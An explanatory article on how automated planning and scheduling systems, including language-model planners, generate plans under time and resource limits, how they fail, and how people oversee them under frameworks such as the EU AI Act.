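# AI planning systems in organisations: how plans are generated under time and resource limits, how they fail, and how people oversee them

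## What an automated planning system does and where people oversee it

An automated planning system is software that works out which actions an organisation should take to reach a goal, in what order, and often at what times and with which people or equipment. Such systems draw on research in automated planning and scheduling, a branch of artificial intelligence that overlaps with operations research, the mathematics of allocating scarce resources. The system's central program, the planner, takes in a description of the situation, the goal and the available actions, and returns a plan.

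Airlines use planners to match pilots and cabin crew to flights within the legal limits on working hours. School districts use them to route buses, and hospitals use them to draw up ward rosters and allot beds. Warehouses use them to decide which worker or robot fetches which item next. Spacecraft operators use them to schedule observations and radio contacts within limits on power, memory and antenna time. Military staffs use them to draft courses of action, which are candidate plans for a commander to consider. A newer kind of planner is the AI agent, a large language model connected to tools so that its output can change things outside the conversation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews agents that do tasks common in office work, such as querying databases, editing code and navigating websites.

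### Plans, schedules and slack

A planner uses a planning model, which describes the possible actions, their conditions and effects, how long they take, the resources they need and the limits on those resources. Model-based planners, which include scheduling optimisers, use an algorithm to search a formal planning model. Language-model planners write the plan directly, as text or commands, and much of their planning model may exist only in the instructions people typed and in what the language model learned in training. Some organisations combine the two types.

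An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A home-care agency has one nurse and three patients to visit on Monday morning. The nurse leaves the office at 8:00. Each drive takes 10 minutes, the first patient's dressing change takes 40 minutes and the second's check-up takes 30. The third patient needs an insulin injection that must start by 10:00. The goal is to see all three patients and meet that deadline. The actions are driving and treating. Each has conditions (the nurse must be at the house before treatment can begin) and effects (after the dressing change, the wound has a fresh dressing and the nurse's bag holds one fewer).

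The sequence "dressing, check-up, injection" is a plan. It becomes a schedule once each action has a start time and a named nurse and car. With the durations above, the nurse reaches the third house at 9:40, which leaves 20 minutes of slack, the delay the schedule can absorb without missing the deadline. The two earlier visits share this slack, so if the dressing change runs 15 minutes over, the check-up can run over by only five.

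The nurse and the car are reusable resources, because a visit occupies them and then releases them. Fuel, dressings and the overtime budget are consumable, because using them reduces the stock. For a reusable resource, the planner must keep demand at any moment within the number available, so it cannot give one nurse two visits at 9:15. For a consumable resource, it must keep total use up to any moment within the starting stock plus deliveries received by then.

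The Monday plan is valid, meaning that it reaches the goal and breaks no constraint if the planning model is right. Whether it is robust depends on how much variation the agency wants it to survive. If each of the two earlier visits may overrun by up to 10 minutes, the worst case is a 20-minute delay, and the nurse still arrives at exactly 10:00. If each may overrun by up to 15 minutes, the worst case is 30 minutes and the plan fails. Calling a plan robust without stating such bounds tells the reader little. Making a plan more robust can also mean more driving. Suppose the three houses lie along one road, with the insulin patient's the farthest out, 30 minutes from the office, and the nurse's shift ends at the last visit. If the nurse went to the insulin patient first and worked back, she would arrive there at 8:30, with 90 minutes of slack, but would drive for 50 minutes instead of 30. A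 planner instructed to minimise driving would therefore choose the Monday plan, which has less slack.

### The planning cycle

Organisations run planners in a cycle. They build the planning model, generate a plan, check it, approve it, execute it, monitor its progress and revise it when it goes wrong. People can step in at every stage, but what they can see and change varies greatly between stages.

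The people who build the model have more control over its plans than anyone else, though they know the least about any particular day. They decide which actions exist, how long each takes, which rules the planner must follow and which it may break for a penalty. Someone at the agency decided that a dressing change takes 40 minutes, and that figure will affect every later plan, but most of the people affected by the plans will never see it.

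During plan generation, an operator can set the goal, the priorities and the computing time, and can ask for alternatives. The computation is hard to follow because the planner may discard a very large number of partial plans before it returns one. Checking the finished plan is easier to follow. A plan checker is a program that steps through the plan and tests each action against a planning model. It will detect that a nurse has two appointments at once, but it will miss a wrong duration if its own model contains the same error.

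The approver sees a finished plan, perhaps with summary figures such as total mileage, and can accept it, reject it, edit it or ask for another. Most people picture this stage when they hear "human oversight". By then, the model and the objective have already ruled out most of what the organisation might have done, and unless the software displays alternatives, the approver has nothing to compare the plan with.

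Once a plan is being carried out, the people on the spot know the most about each task. The nurse can see that the wound has become infected and that the visit will take more than 40 minutes, but can't see how a longer visit would affect the other nurses' rounds. A dispatcher who monitors progress gets reports from everyone but little detail about any one house. The dispatcher can hold a visit, send someone else or call a halt. When a plan no longer works, there are two ways to revise it. Plan repair changes part of the plan and keeps the rest, so that most patients keep their appointment times. Replanning makes a new plan from the current situation, which may be better but may also upset arrangements that people have already made.

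People also have different roles in relation to a planner. Zhu and Cai, writing about AI agents, distinguish the delegator, who sets the objective and holds the legitimate authority, from the operator, who approves, monitors or takes over on the delegator's behalf. Affected people may be neither, and need their own ways to object and obtain a remedy. At the care agency, the director is the delegator, the duty manager is the operator, and the patients are the affected people. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. They also hold that whoever verifies an agent's work should compare the observed state of the world with the objective, and not rely on the model's own account of whether it succeeded. The same caution applies to older software. If a dispatcher's screen shows a visit as "complete" because its scheduled end time has passed, the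 dispatcher cannot tell from the screen whether the visit took place.

### Approving a plan and authorising its execution

A manager who sends out vans with one click approves the plan and authorises its execution at the same time. Military procedure treats these as separate decisions, and in 1993 Austin Tate of the University of Edinburgh proposed building that separation into planning software. His group's planner, O-Plan, already divided the work among three components. The user set goals through a task assigner, and a planner worked out how to achieve them. An execution system, which had a more detailed model of the equipment and surroundings than the planner, carried out the actions and reported failures to the planner as flaws in the plan to address.

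In *Authority Management*, Tate proposed making permission explicit at each of these boundaries. His example is an evacuation of civilians from Pacifica, a fictional island. The operation is divided into phases in which forces mobilise, deploy, carry out the evacuation and wind it up, with supply running alongside. The plan has levels of detail, from the type of mission down to the movements of each unit. Authority to plan extends down to a stated level, and authority to execute covers stated phases. In the American procedure that Tate used as his model, the Joint Chiefs of Staff grant both to a commander through a series of orders.

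| Order | How far staff may plan | What forces may execute |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Concept plan | Nothing |
| Planning | Detailed operation plan | Nothing |
| Alert | Detailed operation plan | Mobilisation only |
| Execute | Detailed operation plan | All phases |

Under an alert order, staff may finish the detailed plan and units may begin to mobilise but not deploy. In Tate's design, the planner would work on each phase down to the authorised level, then suspend, keeping the unfinished items on its agenda until the user authorised it to go deeper. Tate also saw a reason to control planning itself, because news that someone is preparing a plan can change the situation, as when a government publicises its preparations to counter a threat.

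Much of this was still a proposal when Tate wrote. O-Plan's users gave permission to plan and to execute through a simple menu, and control by phase and level was under development. The paper does not test whether the approach helps commanders oversee operations better, but it is also useful for describing oversight in civilian work. A ward manager may approve next month's roster as a basis for leave requests without letting the software send out shifts. An office may approve an AI agent's ten-step plan but authorise only the steps that read files, not the one that pays an invoice. Zhu and Cai describe a similar range of delegated authority, from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes the state of the world. The phrase "a human approves every plan" does not specify which of these permissions the approval grants.

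### Five places where failure can enter

Suppose the insulin injection takes place at 10:25. There are at least five explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The planning model may have been wrong. Perhaps 40 minutes is enough for an experienced nurse who can park outside, but this patient lives on the fourth floor of a building without a lift. The plan was valid under the model, so any checker using the same model would have passed it, and more computing power would not have helped.

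The durations may instead have been accurate and the objective wrong. If the agency told the planner to minimise driving but gave no value to spare time before an urgent injection, the planner followed its instructions when it chose the tighter of two valid plans.

Events during execution can also disrupt a plan, as when a burst water main closes the road for half an hour. No planning model lists everything that can happen, so a plan that is robust within its stated bounds can still fail outside them. The outcome then depends on how soon somebody notices and whether there is still time to send another nurse.

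Execution can also fail when the world behaves as expected, for example if the nurse works from yesterday's list or the software sends the revised route to the wrong phone. Tate drew a related distinction for O-Plan between actions that fail because they were wrong for the job and actions that fail because an unforeseen event stopped them from having their effect. The reason determines whether to repeat the action, replace it or make a new plan, so a monitoring system that records only "visit late" omits information needed for that decision.

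The duty manager who reviewed the plan knew about the roadworks and could have seen the 20 minutes of slack, but approved the round as one of 50 that morning. The manager may have had too little time, or may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without the checks one would otherwise make. A manager can also break a plan that would have worked, for example by swapping two visits as a favour to a patient.

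These faults compound. An objective that favours tight schedules removes the slack that would have covered an underestimated task duration, and a reviewer who sees only mileage cannot notice either problem. An organisation therefore cannot learn much about which part of the system to fix by counting late injections or human overrides.

### What European law requires of the overseers

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers are the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers may build them into the product or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. The European Commission's *Article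 14* page reproduces the text as amended in July 2026.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. Stopping a bus-routing program at 7:45 on a school morning leaves children at the roadside, so a safe halt for a planner presumably means falling back on an earlier plan that drivers already have. Article 14 sets no minimum time for reviewing an output and does not mention showing the reviewer alternatives, although both directly affect whether approving a plan is a meaningful check.

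Deployers are also responsible, under Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, for the competence, training, authority and support of the people who oversee the system, according to the online guide *EU AI Act human oversight*. There is no settled way to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as a continuing challenge to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough.

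Whether a planner is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Three entries in the Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, matter most here. One covers systems that "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The European Commission's *Employment* page lists as an example a shift scheduler that ranks workers on punctuality, refused shifts and customer ratings, and gives the best shifts to the highest-ranked. Software that only suggests busy areas to couriers is not covered if they can ignore it without penalty and the platform does not record who did. A roster planner that treats all qualified nurses as interchangeable also seems to fall outside this wording. The boundary is unclear, though, because the Commission also counts as high-risk a system that assigns teachers or doctors to public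 posts by exam score, preference, vacancy and seniority, on the grounds that the result shapes their working conditions and careers.

Another entry covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 7 of the July 2026 amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency do not perform a safety function. Many vendors would describe a scheduling optimiser in those terms. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes software that adjusts traffic lights in the category, but not traffic-flow analytics. It also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid, although it acknowledges that a malfunction could lead to poor dispatch decisions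 and affect the grid's stability. A planning system can therefore fall outside Article 14 even if its errors could have serious consequences.

Systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or set priorities among emergency calls, have their own entry in the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes a wildfire system that predicts the fire's course and recommends where to send staff, even though people still make the decision. More generally, the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, in its *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, interprets the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because oversight is a duty that follows from the classification.

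These examples all come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), which the Commission issued for comment in May before adopting a final version. The Act covers a planner only if it counts as an "AI system". The Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page notes that not every software application or automated decision-making system qualifies, so some conventional schedulers may fall outside the Act however they are used. The Act also excludes planners used exclusively for military purposes.

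The duties for the Annex III uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). As of December 2026, Article 14 will not bind the providers of these planners for another year.

EU member states must put the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery companies. Its definition of automated decision-making includes software that controls access to work assignments and how they are organised, so it covers the planners that share out rides and deliveries. Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how individual automated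 decisions affect the people who work through the platform. The staff who do this must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for using that authority. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

Under Article 11, a worker affected by an automated decision can ask the platform to explain it and then to review it. The platform must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. That may be soon enough for a lost account or unpaid earnings, but a courier who objects to this evening's route will have finished it by then.

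## How planners order actions and share out time and resources

### Actions, preconditions and effects

Most model-based planners describe actions in a format that goes back to STRIPS, a planning program from 1971. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, define it as follows. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action *o* has three lists: its preconditions pre(*o*), the facts add(*o*) that it makes true, and the facts del(*o*) that it makes false. The planner can use the action in a state *S* only if *S* contains every precondition. The state afterwards is

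(*S* ∪ add(*o*)) \ del(*o*)

which means the old state plus the added facts, minus the deleted ones. The plan must lead from the initial state to a state containing every goal fact.

A planner works out the order of actions from the facts that each action requires, adds and deletes. Suppose a depot sends medicines to a clinic by van. Loading requires "van at depot" and adds "medicines in van". Driving also requires "van at depot", but deletes it and adds "van at clinic". Unloading requires "medicines in van" and "van at clinic", so it has to come after loading and driving. Loading has to come before driving because driving deletes "van at depot". The modeller doesn't have to specify this order, but if they forget to include that deletion, the planner may schedule loading after the van has left.

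The usual language for such models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. Fox and Long designed an extended version for a planning competition in 2002 and describe it in *PDDL2.1* (2011). A PDDL model has two parts. The domain lists the kinds of action, and the problem lists the particular objects, starting facts and goals, so an organisation can keep one domain and write a new problem each morning. Fox and Long followed McDermott's maxim "physics, not advice", which they take to mean that a model should describe how the world works and leave out hints about how to search for a plan.

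In one of their examples, a truck is in Rome with half a tank of fuel and a car is in Paris with a full tank. The goal is to get the truck to Paris and the car to Rome. Each drive lowers the fuel by one level, from full to half or from half to empty. The truck can go from Rome to Paris directly or through Berlin, while the car's only road runs from Paris to Berlin, then Rome, then Madrid.

### Searching forward with an estimate

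The simplest way to find a plan is to start from the initial state and work out every state that can be reached with one action, then with two, and so on. This soon becomes impractical, because with ten usable actions at each step there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 actions. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far each state is from the goal, to decide which state to explore next.

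Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, estimates how many actions are still needed by solving an easier problem in which actions never make anything false, so a van that drives away is also still at the depot. FF finds a plan for this relaxed problem and counts the actions in it. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) explains that finding the shortest relaxed plan for every state is too hard, so FF settles for one it can find quickly. The estimate takes account of actions that serve several goals. If one drive to a hospital allows two deliveries there, FF counts three actions. An earlier planner, HSP, estimated each delivery separately and added the results, so it counted the drive twice and got four. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes a later planner that can use the same estimate as FF.

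In the truck and car example, the search runs like this:

1. At the start, the relaxed plan has three drives, so the estimate is 3.
2. Three moves are possible. Sending the truck to Paris or the car to Berlin lowers the estimate to 2. Sending the truck to Berlin empties its tank, and since no action can then move it, even the relaxed problem has no solution. FF rejects that state.
3. FF accepts the first state it finds with a lower estimate. Suppose it sends the truck to Paris.
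4. From there, moving the car to Berlin lowers the estimate to 1, and moving it on to Rome lowers it to 0, which means that FF has reached the goal.

If none of the next states is better, FF looks two steps ahead, then three, and so on until it finds a better one. It adds the actions leading to that state to its plan and never removes them. Hoffmann and Nebel call this enforced hill-climbing.

The estimate can be badly wrong when a resource can run out. If the car had to finish in Madrid, the estimate would be three drives, although the car has fuel for only two, because driving never empties the tank in the relaxed problem. Similar errors can occur in office work. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) applied FF's estimate to business processes at the software company SAP, where a relaxed plan could archive a customer quote first and then keep processing it, which the real rules forbid.

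Because FF never reverses a choice, it can reach a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. It then starts over with a slower search that always expands the state with the lowest estimate but keeps the others so it can return to them. Given enough time and memory, this second search finds a plan if one exists. Neither search is guaranteed to find the shortest plan, so a detour that looks odd to a reviewer may well be unnecessary.

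### Planning from standard procedures

A hierarchical task network planner uses the knowledge many organisations already have of roughly how a job should go. Its model contains a library of methods, each of which breaks a task into smaller ones. The planner starts with a large task, picks a method whose conditions hold, replaces the task with its parts, and repeats until only actions that someone can carry out are left. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries another method.

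For the task "supply clinic A", one method might be to load a van, drive it there and unload. Another, for when no van is free, might be to book a courier, pack a box and hand it over. The planner searches far fewer combinations than FF would, and staff can recognise the plan as their own procedure. But the planner can put two clinics' orders in one van only if someone has written a method that allows it. Tate's proposal to authorise planning only down to a stated level suits this approach, since the planner can stop with some tasks still unexpanded.

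The original PDDL included a syntax for hierarchical models, but according to Fox and Long it never became a working standard. Hierarchical planners differed too much from one another, and their models often contained guidance on how to solve the problem as well as facts about the world. In an organisation, that guidance may come from staff experience or from habits whose reasons nobody remembers.

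### Actions that take time and use resources

STRIPS actions are instantaneous, but in PDDL 2.1 an action can have a duration. The modeller specifies whether each condition must hold at the action's start, at its end or throughout, and whether each effect occurs at the start or the end. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) describes temporal planners, which use such models, as deciding both which actions to perform and when to perform them, two tasks that researchers had traditionally kept separate.

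In Fox and Long's example, a crane takes five units of time to load a truck, which must stay in place throughout. The crane picks up the cargo at the start and must be holding it at the end, but the model doesn't require it to hold the cargo in between. Fox and Long left this requirement out on purpose, so that a planner could use the crane for something else in the meantime. A modeller who left it out by accident would get valid plans in which the crane puts its load down halfway.

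PDDL 2.1 can also be used to track quantities such as fuel. Fuel use is gradual, but the simpler version of the language changes numbers only at the start or end of an action. Fox and Long recommend the cautious approach of subtracting whatever an action consumes when it starts and adding whatever it produces when it ends. This prevents two simultaneous actions from using the same energy, but it also makes the planner reject some plans that would work, such as one in which a planetary rover digs using power that it is still generating.

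The planner requires a condition to be true before the moment an action needs it. If one van frees a loading bay at 8:30, the next van can't start loading at exactly 8:30, so the planner has to leave a gap, however small. A scheduling program would normally allow the second van to start at 8:30, so a plan that is valid there can be invalid in the planner because it lacks this gap.

*The Case for Durative Actions* (2011) makes the more practical criticism that the language doesn't let a condition apply to just part of an action or an effect occur in the middle of one. If a van needs the bay for only the first 20 minutes of a 30-minute loading job, the modeller must either split the job in two or reserve the bay for the full half-hour. The commentary argues that the view of time behind this design ignores the realities of modelling and running complex systems.

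If the model includes quantities, an organisation can also tell the planner what to minimise. In a second version of the truck and car example, the truck needs 35 units of fuel to reach Paris directly and 80 through Berlin, while the car needs 70 to reach Rome. A planner that minimises total fuel should choose the direct route and use 105 units. It can't minimise distance, because the model doesn't record distance. Fox and Long point out that an objective can also be meaningless. If the planner must maximise the fuel left in the tanks, and the model allows unlimited refuelling with no limit on tank size, it can improve any plan by refuelling once more. Many planners in the 2002 competition ignored the stated objective while searching and used it only to score the finished plan, so a score reported with a plan doesn't necessarily mean that the planner tried to improve it.

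### Scheduling as a set of constraints

Often an organisation already knows what work it has to do and needs only times and resources for it. Cohen, Kress and colleagues (2026), in *Two Communities, One Problem*, study a standard version of this task, the resource-constrained project scheduling problem. Let Sᵢ be the start time of activity *i* and dᵢ its duration. Let rᵢₖ be the amount of resource *k* that the activity occupies and Rₖ the amount available. The schedule must satisfy two kinds of constraint, and many organisations add a deadline Dᵢ as a third:

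- Precedence: Sᵢ + dᵢ ≤ Sⱼ whenever activity *j* needs activity *i* to finish first.
- Capacity: Σ rᵢₖ ≤ Rₖ for every resource *k* and every time *t*, where the sum covers the activities in progress at *t*.
- Deadline: Sᵢ + dᵢ ≤ Dᵢ.

For example, a depot might have two vans and one loading bay. Loading starts at 8:00 and takes 30 minutes per van. Clinic A is 60 minutes away, clinic B is 90 minutes away, and both deliveries are due by 10:15. A dispatcher might well send the van for the nearer clinic first.

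| | Load A first | Load B first |
|---|---|---|
| Van A loads | 8:00–8:30 | 8:30–9:00 |
| Van A arrives | 9:30 | 10:00 |
| Van B loads | 8:30–9:00 | 8:00–8:30 |
| Van B arrives | 10:30 | 10:00 |
| Result | B is 15 minutes late | Both have 15 minutes of slack |

A constraint programme can solve this without trying both orders. It measures time in minutes after 8:00, so the deadline is 135. Van B drives for 90 minutes, so it must leave by 45 and start loading by 15. Van A must leave by 75 and start loading by 45. The bay holds only one van, so one must finish loading before the other starts. If A goes first, B can't start before 30, which breaks its limit of 15, so B must go first. Using each constraint to narrow the possible times is called propagation. On larger problems, propagation rarely settles the whole schedule, so the solver has to guess, propagate again, and back up if it reaches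 a contradiction. Google's *The Job Shop Problem* shows how to write such a programme for a workshop in which each machine can handle one task at a time.

An integer programme represents the same problem with yes-or-no variables. Let yᵢₜ be 1 if activity *i* starts at time *t* and 0 otherwise. Each activity starts exactly once, so Σₜ yᵢₜ = 1, and its start time is Sᵢ = Σₜ *t*·yᵢₜ. An activity is in progress at time *t* if it started within the last dᵢ time steps, so the capacity limit can be written as a limit on a sum of these variables. The number of variables grows quickly as the time steps get shorter. If the planning period is long enough to do the two loads and two drives one after another, the clinic problem needs 46 variables with 15-minute steps and 634 with one-minute steps.

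Integer-programming solvers commonly use branch and bound. The solver first lets the variables take fractional values, as if half of van A could start loading at 8:00 and the other half at 8:30. Solving this easier problem gives a bound, a value that no real schedule can beat. The solver then splits the problem into cases, such as "A starts at 8:00" and "A starts later", and discards any case whose bound is no better than the best complete schedule found so far. *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (2024) found constraint programming better than integer programming on a type of problem that also limits the delay between activities, as when a chilled vaccine must leave soon after loading.

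A schedule that misses a deadline is invalid if the deadline is a constraint, but only scores worse if the deadline is part of the objective. In *Bottleneck Identification in Resource-Constrained Project Scheduling via Constraint Relaxation*, Nedbálek and Novák (2025) use a model of factory work in which projects may finish late with a penalty. If a project is due at Dⱼ and finishes at Cⱼ, its lateness is Tⱼ = max(0, Cⱼ − Dⱼ), and the solver minimises the weighted total Σ wⱼTⱼ. Under these rules, both columns of the clinic table are valid schedules, but loading A first gives a higher weighted lateness. If the depot left out the deadlines and minimised the average arrival time, the two orders would score the same, because the average is 10:00 in both.

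Sometimes no schedule meets every deadline. If clinic A were also 90 minutes away, whichever van loaded second would arrive at 10:30. Planners then need to know which constraints could change. Nedbálek and Novák treat the duration and required order of tasks as fixed by the work, but allow staffing levels to change, by adding workers or moving them from elsewhere. Their software takes a schedule in which a chosen project is late, looks for the shortage causing the delay, and offers a revised schedule with, for example, one employee starting a shift early. Production staff can accept, reject or amend it. At the depot, a second bay for half an hour would let both vans arrive at 10:00, but the solver can propose this only if someone has specified that the number of bays can change. Nedbálek and Novák note that production staff often have to correct automatically generated schedules because the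 software lacks information that the staff have.

### Worst-case difficulty and time limits

A model with 50 yes-or-no facts has more than a thousand trillion possible states, and each extra fact doubles the number. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally assume that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete problems, whose solutions are quick to check, but nobody has proved it.

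Planning is hard partly because even the shortest plan may be very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs has a short description, but its solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Bylander shows how a program can decide whether a plan exists without storing the plan. To check whether one state can reach another in a million steps, the program tries each possible state as a halfway point and checks each half in the same way. This takes about 20 levels of halving, so the program needs to store only a few dozen states at a time, but it may run for longer than anyone could wait.

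Simplifying the actions does not always make planning easier. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exact difficulty is still unknown for actions with one of each. Planning becomes easy in some very restricted cases, such as when actions have no preconditions, but few organisations have work like that.

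Adding time can make planning harder. Rintanen's *Complexity of Concurrent Temporal Planning* shows that planning with overlapping actions can require exponentially more memory than classical planning. Gigante, Micheli and colleagues (2020), in *Decidability and Complexity of Action-Based Temporal Planning over Dense Time*, trace the difference to two details of PDDL 2.1. If an action can't overlap with another copy of itself, temporal planning is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. If copies can overlap and the model sets a minimum gap between conflicting events, the problem is in the harder class that Rintanen identified. If copies can overlap and any gap above zero is allowed, the problem is undecidable, so no program can give a correct answer in every case. A modeller can often avoid the harder cases by giving each van and bay its own name, so that two simultaneous loading jobs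 count as different actions.

Scheduling is easier in one respect, because anyone can quickly check a finished schedule against the constraints. Finding the best schedule is still NP-hard, even when all durations and quantities are small.

These results describe the worst case. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that in almost all the test problems of their day, a program could in principle find a plan quickly if it didn't have to be the best one. Deliveries and ward rosters probably have a similar structure most of the time. But an organisation can't tell in advance which morning's problem will be hard, and the vans still have to leave at 8:00.

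Organisations set a time limit and accept an approximate answer. Many solvers suit this because they find a passable schedule early and keep improving it until time runs out. Search order affects what a solver can achieve within the limit. Cohen and colleagues compared branch and bound with A*, a search method that recognises when two sequences of decisions have led to the same situation and continues from only one of them. A* proved more schedules optimal within the same limits. A version of branch and bound that follows one line of decisions to its end before trying others used less memory and could produce a usable schedule even when time ran out.

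A solver that stops early can still report how much its schedule might be improved. If its best schedule takes ten hours and its bound shows that none can take less than nine and a half, further computing can save half an hour at most. Users don't always see this figure. Job Shop Lib, a programming library for workshop scheduling, labels a result "optimal" or "feasible", and returns an error if it finds no schedule within the time limit. "Feasible" means that the schedule breaks no constraint. In a model that penalises lateness but allows it, the schedule that brings van B in at 10:30 is feasible, and a dispatcher who stops the solver too soon may receive it with that label.

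### Plans written by language models

A language-model planner instead takes a description of the situation in ordinary words and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes probabilities for the next token from the text so far and uses them to select a token. Many current models write out their working at length before giving a plan. In it, they may try loading A first, calculate that B would be late and switch the order. This resembles search and often reaches the right answer, but the procedure doesn't require the model to test each action's preconditions or consider every alternative. A fluently written plan can therefore use the loading bay twice at 8:00. Benchmark tests can measure how often language models make such mistakes.

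*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes a planning system that assists operators at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. A language model first condenses the conversation into a definite task. It then considers each available tool separately and decides whether the task needs it. Next, it writes a complete plan that states which data each step needs and which earlier step supplies them. The system can then pause for an operator to approve, edit or reject individual steps. Steps that only read data can run freely, but those that change the accelerator's settings need explicit human approval.

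Many AI agents instead choose one tool, look at the result and then choose the next. Hellert and colleagues argue that such agents can stray from the overall goal or miss a dependency, and that they give people few chances to intervene before an irreversible action. A complete plan gives the operator something to review. The links between its steps act partly as preconditions, since they ensure that a calculation has its input data. They don't establish that a change of settings is safe in the machine's current state, so that judgement depends on the operator and any other safeguards the accelerator has.

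Combining a language model with a conventional planner can supply some of the missing checks. In one arrangement, the language model translates the user's request into PDDL or a set of constraints, and a solver does the planning. The solver won't violate a constraint it is given, but the translation may leave one out. If the language model omits the fact that the depot has only one bay, the solver will load both vans at 8:00 and report arrivals at 9:30 and 10:00. That looks better than the correct schedule, so a manager who sees only the arrival times has no reason to suspect an error. The manager could catch it more easily if the software turned the constraints back into plain sentences and displayed them before solving.

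The other common arrangement leaves the planning to the language model and passes the result to a plan checker. Given the plan that loads A first, the checker would report that van B arrives at 10:30 against a deadline of 10:15. The language model receives this message and tries again, until a plan passes or the attempts run out. Checking one plan is much easier than searching for one, as the solver must. Somebody still has to write the planning model that the checker uses, and if the language model writes it, the same misunderstanding can appear in both the plan and the check.

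### What each design guarantees

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid under its planning model, and complete if it always finds a plan when one exists. A checker is sound if it passes only valid plans. These guarantees assume the software has no bugs.

| Design | If it returns a plan | If it returns none |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic search such as FF | Valid under the model, but perhaps not the best | No plan exists, provided the complete search finished |
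| Scheduling solver that ran to the end | Valid, and the best for the stated objective | No schedule satisfies the constraints |
| Scheduling solver stopped early | Valid, perhaps with a limit on how much better another could be | Nothing follows |
| Language model alone | No guarantee | Nothing follows |
| Language model that translates for a solver | Valid under the translation | At most, no plan exists under the translation |
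| Language model with a plan checker | Valid under the checker's model | Nothing follows |

Even when a formal planner is used, it can be hard to interpret a failure to find a plan. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, considers models that mix separate actions with continuous change, such as a battery running down. Planning in such systems is undecidable in general, so when a planner fails, its user may be unable to tell whether the task is impossible or the planner missed a solution. A manager who takes "no plan found" to mean the task is impossible may cancel work that could have been done.

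All these guarantees are relative to a model, and a sound solver or checker can't show that the model is right. In the clinic example, every duration is a fixed number. Planning for durations that vary needs further theory, but a fixed number can also be wrong. If the drive to clinic B takes 110 minutes, van B will arrive at 10:20, even though the schedule is optimal for the model. Someone has to check the duration by timing the drive or asking the drivers.

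## What theory says about carrying out a plan when events change

In the two-clinic schedule, every load takes exactly 30 minutes. If each load instead takes between 30 and 45 minutes, loading van B first is still the better order. Van B will still be on time, because even after a 45-minute load it leaves at 8:45 and reaches its clinic at 10:15. Van A has to wait for both loads and then drive for an hour, so it is on time only if the loads take at most 75 minutes in total. If the two durations are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, the total exceeds 75 minutes half the time, so a plan that works for 30-minute loads fails on half of all mornings.

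Putting the average load of 37.5 minutes into the planning model would hide the problem, because the model would show van A arriving at exactly 10:15 and a plan checker would pass the schedule.

Starting at 7:45 restores the guarantee, because even if both loads take the full 45 minutes, they end at 9:15 and van A arrives at 10:15. Starting at 7:50 would cut the chance of a late delivery from 50% to about 6%, so the depot might start the extra five minutes earlier for insulin but not for bandages. The 6% figure assumes that the two loading times are independent. If one slow forklift delays both loads equally, the chance rises to about 17%. The 7:45 start works in either case because it relies only on the 45-minute limit.

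An organisation can allow for variation when it makes a plan, as with the earlier start, or it can plan for the expected case and fix the plan when something goes wrong. Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, note that models which include uncertainty are more demanding to use and still capture only part of what can happen. For example, a depot that opens at 7:45 still needs a way to respond when a load takes 50 minutes.

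### Temporal networks

A simple temporal network is a set of time points, such as "van A starts loading", with limits on the gaps between them. Each limit has the form *Y* − *X* ≤ *c*, which means *Y* comes at most *c* minutes after *X*. A negative *c* sets a minimum wait. For example, if van A must start loading at least 30 minutes after van B, then *B* − *A* ≤ −30.

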